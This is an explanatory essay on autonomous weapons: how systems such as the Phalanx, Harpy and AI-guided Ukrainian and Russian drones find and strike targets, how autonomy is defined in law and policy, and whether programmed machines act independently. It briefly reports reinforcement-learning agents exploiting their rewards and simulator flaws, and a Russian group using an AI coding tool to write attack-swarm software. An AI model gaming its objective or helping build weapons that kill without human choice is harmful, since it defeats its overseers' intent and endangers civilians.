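# The limits of autonomy in military AI: programming, human control and brittleness

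## How a weapon finds and attacks a target by itself

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Selecting means picking out a particular target, such as an incoming missile or a truck on a road, and attacking means using force against it. Warships have carried guns that can do this since 1980. The war in Ukraine has brought related technology to cheap, expendable drones. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and a growing number carry a small computer that can recognise a vehicle and steer the drone into it.

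People programmed, trained and launched all of these weapons, and governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much independence the word "autonomous" should imply. Some reserve it for full autonomy, which would include abilities such as understanding a commander's intent or setting goals. Others care less about the word than about whether anyone can control such weapons or predict what they will do when conditions change. Most of these disputes are about whether a person or the weapon does each part of an attack.

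### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one complete attack, from search through detection, classification and decision to strike. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships at close range, can do all of this alone. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it also checks whether it has destroyed the target.

The crew acts at the start, by switching the gun to its automatic mode. A search radar then scans the air and sea around the ship. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) lists a radar with moving-target indication, a filter that discards echoes from stationary objects. An echo that passes the filter is a detection. At that point the software has only measurements of the object's position, speed and heading. It classifies the object by comparing these with a target profile, the stored description of what the weapon is to attack. In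 air-defence systems generally, the software fires the weapon if the object's speed falls within a set range and its path fits a set trajectory, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A second radar tracks the object for aiming, and the gun fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

A supervisor can watch all this and stop it, if there is time. The current version of the gun gives the crew a better view. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can look at a target through a camera before the gun engages it. The camera helps more against a helicopter or a small boat than against a missile seconds from hitting the ship.

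The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), follows the same steps over a much wider area and for much longer. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), most of these weapons carry cameras so that a person can guide them and choose when to strike. The Harpy, unveiled in the early 1990s, is designed to attack radars. Its sensor is a receiver that picks up radar transmissions. The software compares each signal with stored signatures, and when one matches, the Harpy flies into the transmitter and explodes.

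Nobody has to approve that final dive. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concluded that the last human decision is the decision to launch. When Saxon asked IAI about this in 2015, the company disputed it, answering that a person is always involved in acquiring targets and that its current systems had no such loitering mode. But IAI's publicity at the time described the opposite, and its *HARPY* (2025) still advertises a fire-and-forget, "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". In a brochure, "fully autonomous" means that the weapon needs no guidance after launch. A Harpy lacks full autonomy in the stronger sense because it has one kind of target and cannot consider whether to attack it.

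### Written rules and trained software

Weapons like these mostly run on rule-based software, in which programmers wrote out the conditions for each response. An engineer with access to the code can tell exactly which signal will trigger the weapon, but not which signals it will encounter. The ICRC points out that someone who launches an anti-radar weapon in autonomous mode does not know which radar it will hit, when it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby.

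Written rules work well when a few numbers separate targets from everything else. They are harder to write for camera images, because a tank can appear from any angle, in fog, under netting or half behind a barn, and no programmer can list all the combinations of pixels that could show one. Developers therefore use trained systems, whose responses come from fitting software to examples.

The usual image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The pixels go in as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer gives one number per category, such as tank, truck, person or nothing of interest. With random weights, the answers are worthless. During training, engineers feed in images that people have labelled, called the training data. An algorithm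 measures how wrong each answer is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The trained network may recognise tanks very well, but no line of its code defines what a tank looks like.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law whose network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Ukrainian developers tend to keep their models small, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A small model runs on a cheap chip, and engineers can retrain it quickly when the other side changes its camouflage or puts out new decoys.

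A network gives each category a confidence score, such as 94% for "tank", and the designers set a threshold above which the software accepts the classification. An object with that score counts as a tank if the threshold is 90%, but not if it is 95%. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, where the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, but increases false negatives, where it misses a real one. Setting the threshold is one of the ways a human judgement about acceptable error is built into a machine that later acts alone. The network calculates the score itself, and 94% does not guarantee that the software is right 94 times in 100, especially in scenes unlike its training data.

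Reinforcement learning does not need labelled examples. The developer specifies a reward, such as points for reaching a destination, and the software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn more. This method suits steering and tactics better than image recognition, but it can produce behaviour nobody intended. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which fully met the goal its developers had set.

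A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, and nobody has to write the sequence of steps in advance. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes out a next step, such as a database search. The software carries out that step and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or someone stops it.

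Armed forces already use language models to help prepare attacks. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American targeting software that long relied mainly on image recognition. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited image recognition with raising the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and the addition of Claude with raising it to 5,000. Steckler classes such tools as aids to human staff. Reasoning models are far too slow to control a small drone in combat when they run on the hardware it can carry.

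### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by where the person stands in relation to the weapon's loop of sensing, processing and acting. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves the target. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody intervenes between activation and attack, as with a Harpy in its autonomous mode.

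The hardware can be the same in all three cases. The ICRC reported in 2019 that some border sentry guns pick out human targets by themselves and then wait for an operator's permission to fire, but that manufacturers have also offered versions that fire without permission. A software update can be enough to turn one into the other. The on-the-loop position is the least secure of the three because it gives real control only if the supervisor understands what the system is doing, has time to act and has a working link or switch. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could intervene.

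The person's position also affects how people can follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and places duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilian property or civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful.

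A person in the loop can apply these rules to the target on the screen, but the people who launch a Harpy have to apply them in advance, using what they know about the area and the radars likely to be transmitting there.

### Terminal guidance and jamming

Most AI-equipped drones over Ukraine leave more to people than a Harpy does. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for a Norwegian technology magazine, Valle (2026) reported that pilots still fly them by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. In this method, called terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the drone homes in on it, even if the radio link fails.

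NPR watched a test of The Fourth Law's drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot chose a car that an employee was driving, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres. CSIS saw an earlier demonstration by the same company and described the software that runs after the handover. One algorithm follows the target's movement and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the vehicle's outline to keep the aim on it.

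In that example, the pilot searches and decides, while the machine tracks and strikes. The division is a little less clear in the system that a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described to Pavlov and Hunder for their November 2025 Reuters report. Mex's guidance system has a "memory bank" of cars, motorcycles and other objects. When the pilot sets an aim point two or three kilometres out, the software adjusts it to the car. The pilot has still chosen the car, but the software helps determine exactly where the drone goes.

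Jamming is the main reason for giving the weapon this much control. A pilot needs a radio link to send commands and receive video, and a jammer disrupts that link by broadcasting powerful signals on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the final seconds, when steering matters most. A drone that has locked on to its target from outside that radius no longer needs the link. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit with manual steering.

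Autonomous navigation makes strikes much more likely to succeed, though the figures are rough. CSIS, drawing on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, put the success rate at 10 to 20% without it and 70 to 80% with it. Highly skilled pilots flying by hand reach 30 to 50%, so the gain over them is smaller. A strike counts as a success if it hits the tank anywhere, even where the armour is thick.

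Armies can also counter jamming without adding autonomy. Steckler notes that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and radio jammers cannot block the signal in the cable. For drones that fly too far to use a cable, much of the added autonomy is for navigation. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes long-range Ukrainian drones that work out their position without satellite navigation by comparing the roads, rivers and terrain below with stored satellite images. Russia has fitted its Geran attack drones with a similar system, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A drone that navigates this way may still be flying to a point that a person chose before take-off.

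Terminal guidance helps only if the pilot finds the target before losing the link. If the jamming starts earlier, the drone must either give up or find a target itself, and developers on both sides have worked on drones that can do the latter. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview on drone autonomy, mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can pick out a target from a stored library and strike it with or without a pilot. It also reports that on 6 July a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. Steckler wrote a month later that every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one human pilot. Both can be true, because a pilot can launch a drone, fly it most of the way to a city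 and let the software choose the target.

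## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have been arguing in Geneva for more than ten years about how to define an autonomous weapon. The wording matters because a treaty, ban or promise applies only to what its definition covers. The definition the United States uses includes a drone that a pilot flies most of the way to a city before its software picks a target. The definition Britain published in 2017 excludes that drone and every other weapon known to be in service.

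### The standard definition

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if a supervisor can override it, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous even while a sailor watches it, ready to override it. People can decide in advance what class of object the weapon attacks, as long as the weapon selects the particular target or group of targets. If a person selects the target and the weapon only attacks it, the department calls the weapon semi-autonomous.

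A weapon can select and engage targets without artificial intelligence. Schraagen observes in *Bounded Autonomy* that AI is one of several technologies for doing this. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, two similar naval guns, use methods from the 1970s.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a very similar definition but a different concern. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. As with the anti-radar weapons it discussed in 2019, the ICRC worries that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit or when.

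In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this family of definitions the standard view. A broad definition suits both the Pentagon and the ICRC because each can start with one large category and write different rules for its parts. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which projects need extra review by senior officials. The ICRC wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those aimed at people, and to restrict the rest.

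The newest definition is in the final report of the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026). The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by their operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), made explicit that a weapon can still qualify when its operator has set the target parameters beforehand.

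Many states, including Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, objected to the word "lethal" in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. They argued that killing is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that the laws of war do not sort weapons by lethality. Lundgren and Wood make a related objection to the final wording. They point out that debris from an intercepted missile can kill people below, so a system built only to destroy missiles is still capable of taking life.

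The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the description should give states a common understanding of the subject and remain useful for years. The description creates no obligations by itself. Austria wanted to move straight to negotiating a protocol and Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but both joined the consensus. A shared description helps negotiators who disagree about the rules discuss the same weapons.

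### Definitions with a higher bar

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, the Ministry of Defence stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The definition made this promise easy to keep, because Britain could have bought a weapon that finds and attacks radars by itself without counting it as autonomous.

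The ministry has since replaced the doctrine. Lundgren and Wood describe the 2022 version as less strict, though still narrower than the standard view. Britain has also changed its promise, and now says it neither has nor intends to develop "armed autonomous aircraft systems".

In April 2018 China gave the UN group a list of five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Such a weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill, and it acts without human intervention or control throughout its task. People cannot stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target. It also learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. China told the group the same month that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. If a weapon needs all five features to qualify, any weapon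 with an off switch is excluded, and it is hard to see why an army would want a weapon it could not switch off. The list suits a government that is willing to renounce uncontrollable machines but wants to remain free to pursue other autonomous weapons.

Scholars have had better reasons for defining autonomous weapons narrowly. Lundgren and Wood concentrate on a definition that the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard published in 2022 after reviewing twelve others. Taddeo and Blanchard wanted to separate autonomous weapons from merely automatic ones. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to reach a goal without another agent intervening. It may also be able to learn by changing its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next.

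Lundgren and Wood treat Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as very demanding, and so does Schraagen, who concludes that the Phalanx falls outside it. But Taddeo and Blanchard wrote that a weapon "may" be able to change its rules, which makes learning optional. The remaining requirement, that the weapon can change its internal state, is much easier to meet. Software that goes from searching to tracking to firing changes its internal state at each step, so on this reading the Phalanx could qualify.

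NATO's definition of autonomy can also be read loosely. It refers to a system that pursues desired goals within programmed parameters, using "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Schraagen shows that this seemingly strict definition becomes easier to meet if acquired knowledge can mean specifications that someone loaded beforehand, and situational awareness can mean a running model of the target's position and speed. The Phalanx meets the definition under those readings.

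### What a definition should leave open

Lundgren and Wood's main principle is that a basic definition should not settle in advance the questions people need it to discuss. One such question is whether autonomous weapons exist. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence settled it by adopting a definition that no weapon in service met, and Lundgren and Wood think it did so for political reasons.

Whether anyone can control autonomous weapons also depends on how they are defined. Suppose that a weapon must learn in the field to count as autonomous. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If the weapon can change its own behaviour after it has been tested, the tests no longer show what it will do. Lundgren and Wood conclude that nobody could lawfully deploy such a weapon. It would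 follow that all autonomous weapons are illegal, but only because the definition excludes those that do not learn. Schraagen reaches a similar result, arguing that a commander would refuse to use such an unpredictable weapon.

Lundgren and Wood suggest that weapons that learn in the field may deserve a pre-emptive ban, and they accept that the ban would need a narrower definition covering only those weapons. They object to using "autonomous weapon", the name of the whole class, for that small part of it.

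They also criticise the standard definition. Read literally, it covers combat dogs, and even human soldiers if a soldier counts as a component of a larger military system. It might also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign social media users and sends them propaganda, since the chatbot selects and engages targets. Their worry that a weapon would fall outside the definition whenever it broke down is less convincing, because few lawyers would read "can select" that way. The definition's breadth is a stronger objection, because it puts a ship's last defence against missiles in the same class as a drone hunting people in a town, and a rule that is sensible for the first may be reckless for the second.

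Their alternative starts from a base definition close to the American one, with two corrections. The weapon must be machine-based, which excludes dogs and soldiers, and it need only be able to select and engage targets when working properly. A drafter then adds modules to this definition, such as the level of autonomy, the tasks to which it applies, whether the weapon attacks people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm. A government could then write one rule for fixed systems that shoot down missiles and another for mobile systems that attack people, without reopening the argument about what "autonomous" means.

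This is a good way to write particular rules, and Lundgren and Wood acknowledge that the base definition alone is too broad for most purposes. Landmines, for example, still seem to fit it. The module for "autonomy of level n" also leaves the hardest part, the scale, undefined. Lundgren and Wood refer readers to several existing scales without choosing one, so two governments could sign the same text and disagree about what n means.

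### Three kinds of "more autonomous"

Engineers often distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous machines by how complicated they are. An automatic device reacts to a trigger in one fixed way, as a tripwire does. An automated machine applies written rules to several inputs before it responds. In this scheme, an autonomous machine pursues a goal and works out for itself how to reach it, which makes its individual steps harder to predict.

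The Phalanx is automated in this vocabulary but autonomous under the standard definition. In its 2019 report, the ICRC found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Lundgren and Wood therefore recommend a sliding scale from mechanical reactions to full moral agents.

In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz pointed out that people use "autonomy" for three different things: the task a machine performs, the complexity of the machine, and its relationship to its operator. A weapon can score high on one of these and low on another, so a single scale leaves out information.

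What can go wrong depends most on which step of an attack the machine does alone. This could be any step, from finding the target to assessing the result. Lundgren and Wood observe that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer problems than one that finds the target and hands the tracking to a person.

A complex system can have a modest task. The Fourth Law's drone uses a neural network, but only to help hit a car the pilot has already chosen. A landmine has almost no machinery, yet it determines who dies, and nobody supervises it. The operator's role can also change while the hardware stays the same, as with the sentry guns that manufacturers have offered with or without a requirement that the operator give permission to fire.

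Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without anyone needing to intervene, however simple the weapon is. Britain's 2017 definition was mostly about complexity, specifically the system's capacity to understand. This difference explains much of the confusion when officials from two countries discuss whether they have "autonomous weapons", since both can answer truthfully while using different definitions.

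### Autonomy within limits

Schraagen doubts that any weapon is autonomous without qualification. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is always "bounded" because people have limited memory and attention. They therefore reason with simplified models of the world and settle for choices that are good enough. Schraagen argues that the autonomy of machines is also bounded, because they act independently only within a simplified model of their surroundings that covers a small part of what they could encounter.

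Schraagen uses a framework by the engineer David Kaber to describe unbounded autonomy. Kaber's autonomous agent can keep functioning in its environment, performs without help from other agents, and governs itself, which includes setting its own goals and strategy. An agent that lacks any of these is merely automated, and Kaber recognises no intermediate levels. The Phalanx functions well in its naval setting without help, but it does not set its own mission, so under Kaber's framework it counts as automated. Schraagen relaxes this test and would describe the Phalanx as having some autonomy, within bounds that people have set.

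Schraagen separates platform autonomy, the ability to select and engage targets, from what he calls mission autonomy, which concerns what the weapon should do and under which constraints. People, often hundreds of them, set the mission and may spend months choosing its objectives and limits. In his view, people also do much of the selecting before launch. Programmers specify the target parameters and commanders decide where to use them, so a guided missile and a Harpy differ only in how wide a range of targets people have allowed. He thinks it misleading to call one autonomous and the other not.

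He is right that somebody sets the bounds, but a difference of degree can still be large enough to matter. The pilot who fires a guided missile at an aircraft has seen that aircraft, or at least its radar trace, while whoever launches a Harpy has approved only a category of radars. Under the standard definition, a weapon counts as autonomous once people stop choosing the particular target, and at that point they also know much less about what they are attacking.

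### Six hard cases

The table applies the standard definition, in its American wording, and Britain's 2017 definition to six cases.

| Case | Standard definition | Britain's 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes on the wording, though the US directive exempts mines | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | No, if a pilot chose the aircraft it follows | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No |
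| Harpy in autonomous mode | Yes | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | No, if a pilot chose the target | No |
| Trained attack dog | Yes on the wording, if a dog can be a weapon system; Lundgren and Wood exclude it | Arguably |

The dog is the only candidate in the table that meets the British definition, because it has some grasp of what its handler wants. No one can claim that of a landmine or a Phalanx. The definition excludes every machine in the table, so it is little use to a government that has to write rules for those machines now. It could still help someone asking what would be new about a weapon that understood its orders.

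Whether a landmine selects anything is debatable. It arguably has a very crude target profile, which is anything heavy enough to press the plate. But it also arguably just reacts, and the victim does the selecting by stepping on it. Lundgren and Wood count mines as autonomous weapons under the standard view. The Pentagon avoids the problem by excluding mines from the directive.

The definition depends on who chose the weapon's target, not what it hits. A pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at one aircraft, but the missile may follow a decoy flare or turn towards another aircraft. It then strikes something nobody chose because it has failed, whereas a Harpy is designed to strike radars that nobody chose.

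Terminal guidance falls just outside the standard definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats such "last mile targeting" separately from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. In practice, a small difference in software can determine whether a drone meets the definition. When a drone can only follow the truck that its pilot marked, a person has selected the target. Software that can also search for another truck when the first one disappears lets the drone select a target itself.

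### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported a test that, if the account is accurate, easily meets the standard definition. The source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single mission about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

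According to dev.ua (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and the drones attacked what it found. Nobody had a radio link to them or could see any video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

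The account of the killings comes from Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Gerald Mako noted in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Some headlines nonetheless treated the killings as established, including Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*. Ukraine's rules prohibit using AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and his next product is a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. He was in a position to know about the test, but he also has a commercial reason to advertise it.

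The physical evidence is also thin. Without video from the ten drones, the pilots had to infer what happened from what they saw afterwards, in a sector where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. The date is uncertain too. Two years before the report would be mid-2024, but SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

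The claim that these were the first such killings is doubtful too. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020, though this remains disputed. If landmines count as autonomous weapons, the first such deaths came long before either case.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones found and attacked targets after switching modes and nobody could intervene, which is all the standard definition of an autonomous weapon requires. The task needed very little discernment. To attack whatever is in an area, the software only has to detect something like a person or a vehicle and steer into it. It does not have to tell a soldier from a medic, or recognize that a man is wounded or trying to surrender. It does not even have to tell a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one, as long as whoever chose the area was right that only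 Russians would be there ten minutes later.

A drone that could make those distinctions, and did not attack when it detected a wounded man, would be no more autonomous under the American definition, though it would come closer to meeting the British one.

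## Whether a programmed machine can act independently

If Kokhanovskyy's ten drones did what he described, they killed people whom nobody had picked out. But somebody had loaded their software, chosen the area and sent them there. Some people conclude from facts like these that such a drone does not act independently at all. They see it as a complicated tool that carries out its programmers' instructions, as a washing machine does, and they think the word "autonomous" overstates what it does.

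In 1843, long before electronic computers, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

### The argument from programming

Applied to weapons, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a computer does follows from its program and its inputs.
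2. People supply the program, the goal and the launch.
3. Behaviour that others have fixed in this way is not independent action.
4. Therefore no programmed weapon is autonomous in the full sense.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, makes a similar argument. He compares the software of an autonomous weapon to an office building full of workers. Both carry out decision procedures that a group of people set up, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether a chip or the workers carry them out. On his view, the weapon's apparent decision is the product of many earlier human decisions. He is more cautious than the numbered argument, because he grants that something about learning algorithms might make a machine's decisions truly its own, in which case he would count it as a genuine agent.

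The behaviour of nearly every weapon follows from its program and inputs, even if it uses a neural network. A network only multiplies and adds, and if an engineer gives it the same image twice, it should produce the same scores. Some programs also draw random numbers, but Sparrow (2007) points out in *Killer Robots* that mere randomness does not support a claim to autonomy. If a gun fired whenever a die came up six, nobody would say it had decided to fire.

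This premise doesn't imply that the programmers know what the machine will do, though people easily make that inference. A program fixes the response to each possible input, but the inputs come from the machine's surroundings. For a drone with a camera, they are huge arrays of pixel values that change many times a second. Even with a complete copy of the software, an engineer could not say before launch which truck the drone will hit. If the drone recorded its video, the engineer could later run the recording through the same software and should get the same truck, because the program and the video together determined the choice.

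Programmers can fail to foresee what a machine will do even when it has no cameras and no training. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them by criteria its makers had built in. The engineers who wrote the program could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they could not have worked out its moves in advance.

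### Behaviour that nobody wrote

People write the program for a rule-based weapon like the Phalanx. For a trained system, they supply the training algorithm and the examples or reward, but training produces the weights, which largely determine how the system behaves. Zárdai (2023) observes in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that even the designers of agents that learn to pursue an objective often have difficulty predicting how these agents will behave.

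Reinforcement learning has sometimes produced behaviour that nobody predicted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls such behaviour emergent, meaning that the system finds opportunities its designers did not foresee. He links to an experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek. Hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. The players could also push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

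Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers next did something the researchers had not expected, using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when standing on something. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box as well.

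OpenAI's researchers wrote the simulator, the reward and the learning algorithm, and the box-riding followed from these without anyone writing instructions for it. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, in which people supply the conditions that produce the behaviour. This makes them answerable for running the process, even though they did not plan the box-riding.

The experiment differs from the use of a drone in Ukraine. The players learned tactics over millions of attempts in a world where mistakes were harmless. Most of the networks on drones recognise objects, and nobody wrote their criterion for what counts as a truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes machine-learning weapons as adapting in real time, but a network can surprise its makers without doing that. For example, if most of the trucks in its training images stood on roads, it may have learned to identify trucks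 partly by the road.

Even the written instructions in a weapon's software may no longer come from a human programmer. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that was trying to develop a fully autonomous swarm of small attack drones. According to Anthropic, the group had its coding tool, Claude Code, write and test software for the swarm. A developer in that position may never have read some of the code that will steer the drones, but the goal of building a swarm still came from the developers.

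The premise therefore holds up best for the goal and the launch. Definitions of artificial intelligence often include a goal set by humans. Wood and colleagues adopt one in which a system produces its outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They also quote the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who understands the field as an attempt to build machines that can do more than people have programmed into them. The hide-and-seek players fit both descriptions, since the researchers set the objective and the players found ways of reaching it that no one had programmed. Even the goal is not fully under human control, because developers have to express it as a reward or a set of examples, and either may fail to capture what they want.

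### Causes and ends

The remaining premise, that behaviour fixed by others is not independent action, rules out far too much if "fixed" just means "caused". Human conduct also has causes, such as genes, upbringing and training, and armies deliberately create some of them. Saxon notes that basic training teaches soldiers to shoot, move and communicate by instinct, because those who hesitate endanger themselves and others. A soldier who returns fire before thinking is acting as an instructor trained them to, but nobody concludes that the instructor fired the rifle.

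Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether an action can be free if earlier events determined it. Compatibilists think it can, provided that the person's own reasons and character led to it. Their opponents disagree, but anyone who accepts the opponents' view has to apply it to people as well as drones, so it gives no reason to treat programming differently from other causes that determine an action.

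A defender of the argument can reply that the difference is one of purpose. Evolution had no purpose in producing the soldier, whereas the drone's makers built it for a task. Sparrow's account of autonomy supports a version of this reply. In his view, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. He contrasts this with an agent that follows its own fixed nature or serves the ends of others. On this account, having only the ends its makers gave it counts against the drone's autonomy.

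"Independent" can therefore refer to two abilities that are often found separately: choosing how to pursue a goal, and having goals of one's own. A taxi driver takes the destination from the passenger and picks the streets, so the driver chooses the route independently even though the journey serves someone else's purpose. Drivers also have purposes of their own, such as earning a living, and can refuse a passenger. A Harpy has only the first ability. It selects which radar to strike without anyone's help, but it cannot have any goal other than striking radars, if it can be said to have goals at all.

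The standard definition of an autonomous weapon requires independence only at the moment of action. The argument from programming, read charitably, is about independence in choosing ends. Its conclusion is true of the weapons now in use, which do not choose their ends, but the argument gives little reason to think that no programmed machine ever could. Sparrow takes seriously the possibility of future systems with something like desires, beliefs and values, which they could form and revise for themselves, and such systems would still run on programs.

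The argument does more harm when people use it against the ordinary sense of "autonomy". People can set a weapon's goal without deciding what it hits. A drone strike in July 2026 shows how separate these two decisions can be, and how little of an attack a self-targeting drone may decide for itself.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July Russia launched about six Molniya drones at the city of Zaporizhzhia, about 14 kilometres from the front. Molniyas are cheap fixed-wing attack drones that resemble model aeroplanes. One of them headed for a petrol station. LB.ua later wrote that it hit the station, but fuller accounts differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents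 first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Most of what the public knows about the drone comes from a New York Times investigation. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drew on Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The team found no antennas, so a pilot could not have steered the drone by radio. They also found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The data on the module was not encrypted, and officials told Kramer they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that revealed which types of target it had learned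 to recognise, including propane tanks.

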